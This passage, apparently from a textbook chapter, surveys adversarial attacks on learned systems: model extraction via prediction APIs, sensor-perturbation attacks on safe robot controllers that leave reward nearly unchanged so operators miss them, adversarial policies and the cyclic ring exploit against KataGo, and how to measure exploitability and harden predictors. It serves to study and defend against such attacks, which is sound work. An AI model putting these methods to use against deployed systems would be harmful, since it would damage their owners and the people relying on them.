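Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured how much an opponent gains from seeing its victim's internal state. They trained opponents to beat 20 fixed victims at a simulated football game. Some opponents saw only the pitch, while others also saw the numbers the victim's network computed on the way to each decision. After 5 million steps of practice, the best-informed opponents did as well as the uninformed ones after 50 million, and they also ended up stronger. Both kinds already had generous access because they practised against the real victim, and the tenfold reduction in practice came on top of that.

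Casper and colleagues argue that the defender usually has the advantage, because a model's developers can see inside it and most attackers can't. That seems right for a closed model, provided the developers search it for faults. They lose this advantage if they publish the weights.

An opponent can mount a very effective attack with gray-box access, meaning that it can run the victim's model on any input but cannot see the weights. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained with this kind of access to KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. After practising against KataGo, the opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. An opponent with its own copy of the victim's model can do all this practice in private, so the victim sees nothing until the attack arrives.

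### Copying a model by querying it

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2016) showed that customers of an online prediction service could use it to reconstruct the model behind it, even though the seller can see, count and charge for each query. Researchers call this model extraction. The paper demonstrated it on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, and attributed much of the attack's efficiency to features offered for convenience, such as confidence scores.

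Confidence scores help because they carry much more information than a yes or no. For example, a logistic regression with 20 features has 21 unknown numbers, and each exact probability gives one equation for them, so 21 well-chosen queries can be enough to recover the model. Returning only the decision makes extraction harder, but the paper found that an attacker could still train a potentially harmful copy on decisions alone. Decisions reveal almost everything about a very simple rule. If the lender uses a single cut-off between 0 and 1, each well-chosen application halves the range that could contain it, so ten applications narrow the range to about 0.001.

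*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) finds that critical problems remain open in both attack and defence, and that practitioners struggle to choose a defence that fits their situation. Query limits and coarser answers make the predictor harder to copy, but a victim should also plan for somebody having a copy. An opponent in adversarial optimisation doesn't need a good copy, because it only has to find some cases that the predictor gets wrong.

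### Learning from twenty recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no queries. The victims were controllers that learn to do a task while keeping safety violations rare. The opponent learned about the victim only from 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe operation. It could also practise the same task in a matching environment, but in most tests it did so for only about 40 episodes.

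The opponent used the recordings to learn how the robot's situation changes after each action. It also compared the recorded situations with those its own practising controller got into, and learned to give bad scores to situations that safe controllers seem to avoid. The practising controller then stood in for the victim. While the victim was running, the opponent searched for small changes to the sensor readings that would lead the stand-in towards a badly scored situation, and fed the changed readings to the victim.

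Fan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks with three sizes of change, 15 conditions in all. The attack did more damage than random changes of the same size in 12 of them. In 7 of the 12, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own internal estimates of reward and cost. On a driving task, the average number of speeding steps per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.9. The task reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator watching the reward would have seen little sign of the attack.

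The attack also worked on a small physical robot. The robot drove off its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 20 undisturbed runs and none of 5 with random changes.

Keeping the recordings private may not help much. When the opponent learned from a different safe controller for the same task, the attack typically did about as much damage as before (a median ratio of 1.03). Fan and colleagues also tried spoiling the recordings with noise or random behaviour. This weakened the attack on one task, made little difference on another, and sometimes made it up to 25 times as damaging on a third.

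These results give more reason to worry about what an opponent can learn than about what it can influence. The opponent could alter every sensor reading the controller received, which on the real robot meant assuming that someone had already compromised its perception software. That is close to what Manheim calls hacking. The researchers also didn't test what happens when the practice environment differs from the real one. An operator who publishes recordings should therefore first check whether outsiders can affect the sensors.

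### Attacks that carry over to other models

An opponent with no access to the victim may still be able to practise on a similar model. Wang and colleagues took the program they had trained only against KataGo and matched it with two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but amateurs beat the program at ordinary Go, so it should win almost no games against either. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo evidently share some of KataGo's weakness.

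One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better with the same idea after studying the trained program's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert led the opposing program into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. KataGo misjudges such groups so badly that it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. On a public Go server, the expert won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

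The difference is probably due to what each attacker had learned. The trained program looks ahead before each move and predicts the replies with KataGo's network. Against Leela Zero those predictions keep failing, and the program has little general skill at Go to fall back on. The expert borrowed only the idea that these programs misjudge ring-shaped groups, and could deal with unexpected replies by playing ordinary good Go.

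The figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the 90 per cent comes from games against another copy of KataGo. The human wins against other programs show that the idea carries over, but there are too few of them to tell how reliably. Transfer was uneven even between versions of KataGo. The program trained against the latest version also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but did poorly against an even earlier one.

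A victim should therefore identify the public models that resemble its own in training method or data, and track the weaknesses people find in them. The most dangerous weaknesses are those someone can explain in a sentence, because people who could never have found them can learn them by word of mouth.

### The case for hiding the rule and the case against it

Secrecy works very well if applicants know so little about the lender's rule that they don't try to change their scores. A cut-off of 0.5 then makes no mistakes and, unlike the published 0.6, puts no burden on qualified applicants. Secrecy can also delay the discovery of the referral box. In the Kenyan experiment, both rules did better when participants couldn't see them.

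Outsiders do learn something about a secret predictor. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites the mass of online advice on improving credit scores, and a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. People then act on a partly mistaken idea of the rule, which can be worse for the victim than if they knew the rule exactly.

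In their model, the victim commits to a classifier f without publishing it. Subjects see some of its decisions, form an estimate f̂ and make their best response to f̂. With x_f for the features a subject chooses in response to f, as before, the "price of opacity" is

P( f(x_f̂) ≠ y ) − P( f(x_f) ≠ y )

If the victim's error rate is higher when its rule is secret than when the same rule is public, the victim should publish the rule.

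Ghalme and colleagues mainly study a firm that has already made its rule stricter to allow for gaming and then also keeps it secret, as the lender would by hiding its 0.6 cut-off. Suppose applicants believe the cut-off is 0.55. Those between 0.45 and 0.55 raise their scores to 0.55 and fail. Those between 0.55 and 0.6 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. The lender wrongly rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.6, or 10 per cent of applicants, whereas it would have made no mistakes with a public rule. If applicants instead believe the cut-off is 0.65, those between 0.5 and 0.55 give up because it seems out of reach, and the lender wrongly rejects 5 per cent.

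A very small misunderstanding can do the same damage. If applicants believe that the cut-off is 0.599, they disagree with the lender about only 0.1 per cent of scores, but everyone who raises a score stops just short of the real cut-off, and the error is still 10 per cent. Ghalme and colleagues use the name "enlargement set" for the people whose result depends on whether the rule is public, because this set can be much larger than the set of cases on which f and f̂ disagree. Sensible applicants would probably aim a little above their best guess. If they all aimed at 0.61, the lender would wrongly reject only 1 per cent.

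The paper proves that everyone in the enlargement set would pass if the rule were public and fails when it is secret. It follows that

price of opacity = share of qualified people in the set − share of unqualified people in the set

where both are shares of the whole population. With the 0.6 cut-off, the set contains only qualified people, so secrecy costs 10 percentage points. With the 0.5 cut-off and applicants who guess too low, it contains the unqualified people between 0.4 and 0.5, and secrecy saves 10 points. So secrecy can protect a rule that ignores gaming and spoil one that allows for it. A victim that combines a strict rule with secrecy, hoping for double protection, may do worse than with either alone.

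A victim usually can't tell who in the set is qualified, but the paper gives a condition that doesn't require knowing this. The price must be positive if the set contains more than twice as many people as the rule gets wrong when it is public. Every unqualified person in the set is one of the public rule's mistakes, so in that case more than half of the set must be qualified.

In a simulated population, keeping the rule secret raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when each subject had seen only a few decisions. The increase fell to about 30 points once they had seen around 100, and then stopped falling. This setting is harsh, because subjects can move by two standard deviations and the rule is accurate only if nearly half the population moves the right distance. A test with 20,222 real loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, is more realistic, although the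 researchers simulated how borrowers would respond. There, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 points when subjects had seen few decisions and still by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. In these tests, secrecy most hurt people with few connections, who had fewer decisions to learn from.

Secrecy can still be the better choice if the victim knows what people believe about its rule. If applicants always guessed the cut-off 0.05 too low, a secret cut-off of 0.5 would make no mistakes, because anyone who raised a score would stop at 0.45. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a victim that can predict people's estimate of its rule can learn a good rule from data, much as it could with a public one. But a victim that hides its rule will seldom know how people have misunderstood it, and the misunderstanding may not last.

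### Rules that change over time

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), subjects arrive one after another and the victim keeps adjusting its rule. The subjects can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as students do when universities publish past cut-offs. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the next one, with γ between 0 and 1.

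In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the victim's mistakes, in some settings by about 1/(1 − γ), because subjects keep responding to old rules after the victim has found a better one. With γ = 0.9, they do so for about ten rounds. For example, if the lender quietly raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, qualified applicants between the two cut-offs would see no reason to act, and the lender would wrongly reject all of them until they learned of the change.

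In other settings the factor is k_in, the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same set of features. When the rule is public, applicants who can't pass have no reason to change their features, so the victim sees the true features of everyone it rejects. When the rule is hidden, some of these applicants change their features and are rejected anyway. The victim sees only their new features, which could have come from any of up to k_in starting points, so it learns less from each mistake.

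These results assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly, that the victim doesn't randomise and that subjects arrive in the least convenient order. More importantly, they assume that subjects know all the past rules. The paper therefore makes a good case against keeping the latest update secret, but it has little bearing on a rule that outsiders have never seen.

### Drawing the rule at random

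A player can also keep an opponent uncertain by randomising. In rock-paper-scissors, this works only if the player hides each move until the opponent has chosen. But in strategic classification, Hutton and colleagues report, citing Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), the victim does better to draw a rule at random and show it to the subject before the subject responds. If subjects know only the probabilities, the number of mistakes the victim makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of subjects, while showing them the drawn rule makes slower growth possible.

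A random rule can be useful even when every applicant sees which rule was drawn, because someone else may decide who applies. In the model, whoever picks the next applicant knows the probabilities but must choose before the draw. The lender's broker could be in this position. Randomising also lets the victim occasionally accept everyone. Applicants then have no reason to manipulate their features, so the victim sees the true ones and can discard rules that would have misjudged them. The drawback is that the victim also accepts some unqualified applicants.

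Hutton and colleagues show that the benefit of randomising depends on how long the process runs and whether a perfect rule exists. If a perfect rule exists, randomising can reduce mistakes over a short run, but over a long enough run it can't improve on the basic worst-case limit for rules without randomness. If no rule is perfect, a randomised method can keep its excess mistakes about as low as in ordinary learning, where there is no manipulation. These results assume that the victim knows which moves people can make.

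A lender that already knows the applicants' reach has nothing to gain from choosing its cut-off at random. If it tossed a coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.6, it would get 5 per cent of decisions wrong on average, whether or not applicants saw the result. Publishing a cut-off of 0.6 would avoid all of those mistakes.

The choice between publishing and hiding therefore depends mostly on whether honest people have to respond to the rule. Honest bank customers don't need to change their behaviour to get past a fraud detector, so hiding its details mainly misleads fraudsters and is probably worthwhile for as long as they stay secret. Loan and university applicants often do have to respond, and a strict rule is accurate only if the qualified ones know how to respond. Once the lender has dealt with the referral box, it should publish the 0.6 cut-off.

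### Choosing a rule without knowing the opponent's aims

The lender could calculate that cut-off only because it knew what acceptance was worth to applicants and what a point cost them. VISER, short for "victim is secure, exploiter best-responds", is McMahan and colleagues' answer for a victim that knows nothing of the kind. The victim finds the lowest payoff that each of its strategies could bring, whatever the opponent does, and picks a strategy for which this lowest payoff is as high as possible. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy. If A is the table of the victim's payoffs, x its probabilities of choosing each row and y the opponent's probabilities of choosing each column, the victim solves

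max over x of ( min over y of xᵀAy )

The opponent can work out the set of strategies that solve this problem, because it knows A. It may not know which of them the victim will pick, so it chooses the response with the highest worst-case payoff for itself across the set.

Suppose a victim has to choose between two rules with these payoffs per case:

| | Opponent behaves as in past data | Opponent changes its behaviour |
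|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3 | 0 |
| Cautious rule | 2 | 1 |

VISER selects the cautious rule because it guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while the standard rule can earn 0. Mixing the two doesn't raise the guarantee. A victim that uses the standard rule with probability p earns an average of 2 + p if the opponent behaves as usual and 1 − p if it doesn't, so the guarantee is highest when p is zero. An ordinary test on past data would favour the standard rule if the opponent had behaved as usual in 95 per cent of cases, because the standard rule would have earned 2.85 on average and the cautious rule 1.95.

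The opponent's response depends on its own payoffs, which the victim can't see. Suppose that changing its behaviour would raise the opponent's earnings from 1 to 4 under the standard rule but lower them from 2 to 1 under the cautious rule. The opponent then doesn't change its behaviour under the cautious rule, and the victim earns 2. If the victim had chosen the standard rule, the opponent would have changed its behaviour and the victim would have earned nothing, despite that rule's good record in past data. In McMahan and colleagues' tests on random games, victims likewise tended to earn much more than their guarantee, presumably because an opponent pursuing its own aims often has no reason to do what harms the victim most.

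Both players can compute their strategies quickly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and the approach extends to games with many steps. The prediction of the opponent's behaviour assumes that both sides plan for the worst case and know this about each other, but the victim's guarantee holds without that assumption.

VISER is too pessimistic if the opponent will go on behaving as usual 95 per cent of the time. Its cautious rule then earns the victim 0.9 less per case than the standard rule, for protection the victim hardly needs. The standard rule is the better choice whenever the usual behaviour is more likely than not. VISER makes sense when the opponent can find out which rule is in use and respond, because past frequencies are then a poor guide. A victim can also compromise by using the standard rule in 10 per cent of cases. Its guaranteed average payoff then falls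 from 1 to 0.9, but its average payoff when the opponent behaves as usual rises from 2 to 2.1.

The guarantee also covers only the options in the table. Suppose the opponent has a third option the victim overlooked, under which the standard rule earns 0 and the cautious rule loses 5. A victim that chose the cautious rule for safety could then lose 5 per case, and the standard rule would have been the secure choice.

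## Measuring how far a fixed predictor can be exploited

VISER needs a table of payoffs, which nobody can write for a predictor that plays Go or controls a robot, because the opponent has too many possible strategies to list. The victim can still estimate the predictor's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can win against it than against perfect play. To do this, the victim freezes the predictor, has somebody search for a strategy that beats it, and measures how much that strategy wins.

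### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Let π be the victim's strategy, ν the opponent's, and u(π, ν) the opponent's average payoff when the two meet. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

exploitability of π = ( max over ν of u(π, ν) ) − v

The first term is the opponent's payoff from its best response. The second term, v, is the value of the game to the opponent, meaning the average payoff it could secure against a perfect player. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0.

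Suppose the victim plays rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 30 per cent.

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

An opponent that mixes its moves earns a weighted average of these rows, so it can't earn more than 0.1, which is the victim's exploitability. An opponent that plays at random earns the plain average of 0, so no number of games against random players would reveal the victim's bias toward rock. Even with an opponent that earns the full 0.1, an assessor needs several hundred games to be sure of the edge, because luck typically moves the average over 100 games by about 0.08.

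Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, because an opponent who always plays scissors beats it every time. Its exploitability is therefore 1, ten times the victim's. Researchers call a strategy trained to beat one particular victim an adversarial policy, whether or not it does well against others.

Papers don't all calculate exploitability with the same formula. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages how much each player could raise its payoff by switching to a best response. For two players with opposed interests, this equals the average of the two strategies' exploitabilities. If the victim above meets an opponent that always plays paper, this measure gives 0.55, although the victim's own exploitability is 0.1.

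In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, which is too many for an exact calculation, so an assessor has to train an opponent and see how well it does.

### Why attacking a frozen victim is easier than defending it

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out that freezing the victim turns this search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through trial and error in an environment with fixed rules. A game normally breaks that assumption, because what happens next depends on both players and the other player may change. If T(s, a_O, a_V) gives the next state after the opponent does a_O and the victim does a_V, then against a frozen victim the opponent faces

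T_O(s, a_O) = T(s, a_O, a_V), where the victim draws a_V from π(s)

Since π never changes, the victim is part of the opponent's environment. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's three moves then have fixed average rewards of 0, 0.1 and −0.1, and any standard learning method will settle on the second move without needing a model of the victim.

Gleave and colleagues argue that frozen victims are realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it so that it can't develop new faults. An opponent can therefore target a model that doesn't change.

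McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, put the point in terms of computing time. Their opponent can interfere at up to four points: the true state of the world, what the victim observes, the action it takes and the reward it receives. The opponent can make only changes from a permitted set, such as those that wouldn't arouse suspicion. For any fixed victim, they show that an opponent can compute the best attack in a time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the environment and the victim's strategy. (This doesn't make the best attack on a Go program practical to compute, since the environment is itself astronomically large.)

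Defence is harder because the victim must choose the strategy that does best after the opponent has responded to it. If the opponent can falsify the victim's observations, the victim must also act without knowing the true state, and finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. The problem is mostly easier if the victim sees the true state and the task has a fixed number of steps. The victim can then start at the last step, work out the opponent's best reply to each action the victim could take, choose the action that leaves the victim best off, and repeat this for each earlier step.

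In one example, a robot crossed a 10 by 10 grid with patches of lava and scored 3 when undisturbed. An opponent that could interfere only in two corner regions reduced the score to −100 by falsifying the robot's observations and to −160 by changing its actions. A robot that planned for the attack went between the two regions and still scored 3. Avoiding the attack didn't lower its score because another route was just as short, which is partly luck. The hardness result is also a worst case, so some problems of defending against false observations will be manageable. But the general pattern suggests that an organisation can often measure its exposure with standard tools well before it knows how to remove it.

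### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues tested the idea on two-player games between simulated robots. Bansal and colleagues had earlier trained the victims through self-play, against versions of each other, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each opponent trained for 20 million steps against one frozen victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The opponents could see what the victim did but not the inside of its network.

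| Game | What the trained opponent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to get past a blocker | Lay crumpled on the ground | Won 86%; a normal blocker won 47% |
| Kick and Defend: a penalty shoot-out | Never stood up in goal | Won more often than the normal goalkeepers against the median victim |
| Sumo Humans: the first to fall loses | Knelt in the centre of the ring | One victim fell over in 88% of bouts; won 62% and 45% against two others, less than normal opponents did |
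| Sumo Ants: the same with four-legged robots | Found no comparable trick | Did poorly |

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner fell over without the blocker touching it. Strange behaviour alone didn't cause this, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time in that game and in sumo. They won up to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, but there the kicker can miss on its own. The opponent that searched for a way to win succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for random movement, so random testing can reveal little about an opponent that searches.

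To find out how the crumpled blocker won, the researchers blinded the runner to it by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant, typical starting position. The blinded runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the crumpled blocker. Against a normal blocker, blinding hurt the runner, and the blocker's wins rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The crumpled blocker had therefore been winning entirely through what the runner saw. An assessor can similarly find which influence channel an attack depends on by cutting off one channel at a time and rerunning the attack.

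Gleave and colleagues also suspected that victims are easier to exploit when the opponent controls more of what they observe. The humanoid's joints supply 24 of the victim's inputs and the ant's supply 15, which fits the results in sumo. But this is weak evidence, because a four-legged body is also harder to knock over.

### The attacks on KataGo

These robots were never very good at their games, whereas Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far better than any human, and it learned an adversarial game through self-play, which in an idealised form leads in theory to unexploitable play. Go enthusiasts had also used it since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

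For any position, KataGo's network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo normally uses both to search a tree of continuations before moving. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits mean stronger play. Even without search, the attacked version plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players.

The opponent had the same general design as KataGo but started from a random network. It learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. An untrained opponent would have lost almost every game to a strong version and learned slowly, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

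The opponent's tree search also differs from the one used in self-play. A program in self-play can predict its rival's replies with its own network because the rival is a copy of itself. This opponent plays against KataGo, so it predicts the replies with KataGo's network. The simplest version of the search models KataGo as moving without searching. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's whole search, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes.

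The first successful opponent won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on a single graphics processor, which was 0.13 per cent of the processor time used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The opponent secured one corner and left hopeless stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree to remove these stones, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, an area with enemy stones in it doesn't count. When KataGo passed, the opponent passed too and won, because its corner counted and KataGo's large area didn't.

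The researchers then patched KataGo by hard-coding a rule that it may not pass while passing could still change the result. The patched program was about as strong as before, and the passing opponent lost all 1,000 games against it. When they repeated the training process against the patched version, they got a new opponent, which they call cyclic. It uses a completely different strategy, the ring attack that the Go expert later learned from it.

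| Victim | Opponent's strategy | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | Passing | 1,000 | 0% |
| Patched, no search | Cyclic | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits per move | Cyclic | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original, 4,096 visits | Cyclic | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original, 1 million visits | Cyclic | 50 | 82% |
| Original, 10 million visits | Cyclic | 50 | 72% |

The cyclic strategy also beats the original program, so the patch didn't create the second weakness. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few users could search that much even if it stopped the attack. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent. The downward trend is clear enough, and Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes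 a victim more robust but isn't a sufficient defence.

The cyclic attack took 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, about 109 times as much as the passing attack. Part of the increase came from training against victims that search, so the patch doesn't account for all of it. On one graphics processor, the passing attack would take about three weeks and the cyclic attack about six years.

### What the circular ordering shows

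KataGo beats human professionals, who beat amateurs. Amateurs beat the cyclic opponent, which beats KataGo. This circular ordering is called non-transitive. The researchers looked for it deliberately, because a win by a better Go player wouldn't reveal a particular flaw in KataGo. An opponent that loses to amateurs can't be winning through general skill.

The circle also counts against an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), which Wang and colleagues cite, that games like Go become more transitive as players get better, so that among very strong players the better one should reliably win. If that held here, a self-play program as strong as KataGo would rarely lose to a weak one. The robots show a similar circle: the normal blocker beats the blinded runner, the blinded runner beats the crumpled blocker, and the crumpled blocker beats the runner that can see.

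A rating that puts every player on one scale can't represent these results. The Elo system used in chess predicts that the higher-rated player will win more often than not. Whatever ratings KataGo, the amateurs and the cyclic opponent have, at least one of the three pairwise predictions must be wrong.

### What the assessor has to decide

The first step is to choose the opponent's objective. In Go, winning and making KataGo lose are the same objective. But most real interactions can benefit both sides, and in those an opponent trained only to do harm may simply refuse to take part.

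Imagine two delivery robots that meet in a corridor. Each gets 1 if they pass smoothly and 0 if they get in each other's way, and either can park across the corridor, which costs both of them 1. A purely harmful opponent always parks. Its victim can't do anything about that, so the test reveals nothing that the victim could improve. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They rule it out by requiring that the opponent's strategy be a best response to at least one strategy that a partner might play:

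choose ν to minimise the victim's payoff, subject to ν being a best response to some π′

Parking is never a best response, so the constraint excludes it. If the victim always keeps right, the worst remaining opponent always keeps left, which is a best response to a partner who also keeps left. The victim scores 0 against this opponent, and that score shows that it depends on a convention others may not share. A victim that picked a side at random would average 0.5 against an opponent that always keeps left or one that always keeps right.

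The training method enforces the constraint with an extra agent called a manipulator. The opponent learns only to score well with the manipulator, and the manipulator acts in ways that teach the opponent habits that clash with the victim's. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and a score, a victim trained through self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the opponent this method found. The victim's strategy relied on the two cooks always walking round each other clockwise, but the opponent went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other.

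The score of 4.6 shows how badly two sensible habits can clash, but not how a selfish opponent would behave. The cooks share the score, so the opponent also got only 4.6, and a selfish one would have learned to walk clockwise. An assessor who expects self-interested opponents should therefore reward the trained opponent with what the real one would gain. In the lending example from the earlier sections, an applicant's gain is acceptance minus the cost of getting it. A search that rewarded harm to the lender might instead find that qualified applicants could hide their good scores and be turned away, which no applicant would want to do.

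Before measuring, the assessor must also list what the opponent can change. This is easy in Go, because the rules list every legal move. A search program that can change the lender's scores but can't tick the referral box will find the 10 per cent error but not the 50 per cent one. An assessor who leaves a channel out of the search will miss it, just as the designers did.

The test should give the opponent at least as much access and compute as a real opponent could get. An accurate model of the victim can matter a lot. Against KataGo with eight visits per move, the passing opponent won 15 per cent of its games when it assumed that KataGo didn't search, and 88 per cent when it simulated the search. But more search by the opponent didn't always help. The cyclic opponent did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more may have hurt it. A useful report gives the win rate together with the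 compute used to find the strategy, so that the reader can judge who would have enough compute to do the same.

Finally, the assessor should test the victim with the same settings it will use in practice. The same KataGo network loses 100 per cent of its games to the cyclic opponent when it plays without search and perhaps 72 per cent when it searches with ten million visits, so a loss rate measured at one setting can't be assumed to hold at another.

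### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

Two studies have compared how good agents are with how exploitable they are. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The game's champion program, ByteRL, picks each move directly from its network. Rubin built an agent that also searches, by sampling hands and decks the opponent might hold and checking how each plan would turn out. One version was roughly even with ByteRL, winning 50.5 per cent of their games.

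He then trained an exploiter against each frozen agent. The exploiters ended up winning 90.1 per cent of games against ByteRL and 61.9 per cent against the searching agent. An unexploitable agent would hold any opponent to about 50 per cent, so the exploiters' edges were roughly 40 and 12 points.

The comparison is rough because the two searching agents were set up differently. The one that played the exploiter sampled 16 possible worlds per decision and knew the other player's deck, while the one that drew with ByteRL sampled 64 and didn't know the deck. Rubin also ran only one attack per agent. A second configuration, with 64 samples, held the exploiter to 69.3 per cent. Single runs are too little evidence to conclude that more sampling makes an agent easier to exploit, but both searching agents did far better against the exploiter than ByteRL did, which is consistent with the effect of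 search on KataGo.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), reports a similar test with the fighting game Street Fighter II. It compared five ways of training agents against each other, including league training, in which some members of a population specialise in finding the others' weaknesses. An exploiter trained against the best agent from each method won 88 to 100 per cent of its fights. Human players also found simple tactics, such as a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks, that beat the agents fairly consistently.

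League training made the agent much better at beating other agents but hardly any harder to exploit. On the left side of the screen, the best league-trained agent had an Elo rating of 1682, and the best agent from the simplest method had 1082. A 600-point gap means the stronger player should win about 97 per cent of the time. Yet the exploiter beat the league-trained agent in 94 per cent of fights and the other in 96 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

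In other cases, further training can make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The exploiters used small networks, on the grounds that a frozen agent is a simpler problem than a changing one. Freezing the agent does make the problem stationary, but the best response to a good bluffer may still be complicated. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred because the exploiters were too weak to find that response.

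### What a result proves

An exploit that somebody has found gives a lower bound on exploitability. For any opponent strategy ν,

u(π, ν) − v ≤ exploitability of π

because the best response earns at least as much as ν. If an opponent wins 97.3 per cent of games, the victim is at least that exploitable, apart from sampling error, and no argument about the quality of the search can make the result go away.

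A failed search for an exploit proves much less than a successful one. The passing opponent's 1,000 defeats are evidence only about that opponent, which almost certainly wins less than 0.4 per cent of games against the patched KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tried several scripted attacks on the patched program, and none worked well. The next opponent won all 1,048 of its games, even though the earlier results would have looked like good evidence that KataGo was now safe.

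Lauffer and colleagues report another example, from a coin-collecting game where the players couldn't see each other. A victim trained through self-play scored 0.98 in training. An opponent trained under their constraint to lower its score brought it down only to 0.96, which made the victim look robust. A second opponent, under the same constraint, looked for behaviour that another agent could cope with and the victim couldn't, and it brought the score down to 0.16. The first opponent had been trained to push the score as low as it could, so its training had failed to find the more damaging behaviour that the constraint allowed.

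Sometimes an assessor can tell that a search has failed. One sumo victim lost only 45 per cent of its bouts to the opponent trained against it, less than it lost to an ordinary opponent. The ordinary opponent then gives the better lower bound, so the assessor should report the highest figure from all the opponents tried. It also makes sense to run the search on a version of the predictor with a known flaw, such as KataGo before the patch. If the search misses that flaw, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

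To estimate its expected loss, the victim also has to multiply the opponent's win rate by the harm from each defeat and how often opponents would attack. A 1 per cent success rate could ruin a bank that pays out on each success, while KataGo's owners lost only games.

### Whether Go is a special case

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend trying the attack on strong systems in other games. Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues also describe work by Timbers and colleagues (2022), who trained opponents against a private replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. Those opponents won 90 per cent of games against the replica without search and 65 per cent against it at 800 visits. All of this evidence comes from Go programs that learned in much the same way.

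Outside Go, trained exploiters have beaten the robots, ByteRL and the fighting-game agents, so exploitability is clearly common among agents that learn from playing each other. But none of these cases is a good test of the objection. Ding's agents are well short of superhuman, since the game's built-in opponents beat most of them, and ByteRL won its title against other programs, not people. The nearly perfect limit hold'em player mentioned earlier shows that a program can be both very strong and almost unexploitable, but limit hold'em is a far smaller game than Go. It is still unknown whether a superhuman agent in another large game would lose to a trained opponent as badly as KataGo did.

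## Retraining the predictor against opponents

In adversarial training, the victim searches for exploits, trains the predictor on the ones it finds, and then searches again. This reliably removes those exploits, but new ones often still work.

### What the training minimises

Ordinary training chooses the predictor's parameters θ to make its average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible on past cases. Adversarial training first changes each case in the most harmful way available:

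choose θ to minimise the average over cases (x, y) of ( max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) )

Here f_θ is the predictor, y is the right answer, and S(x) is the set of changed versions of x that the designers think an opponent could produce. The inner maximisation is the opponent's problem, and the outer minimisation is the victim's.

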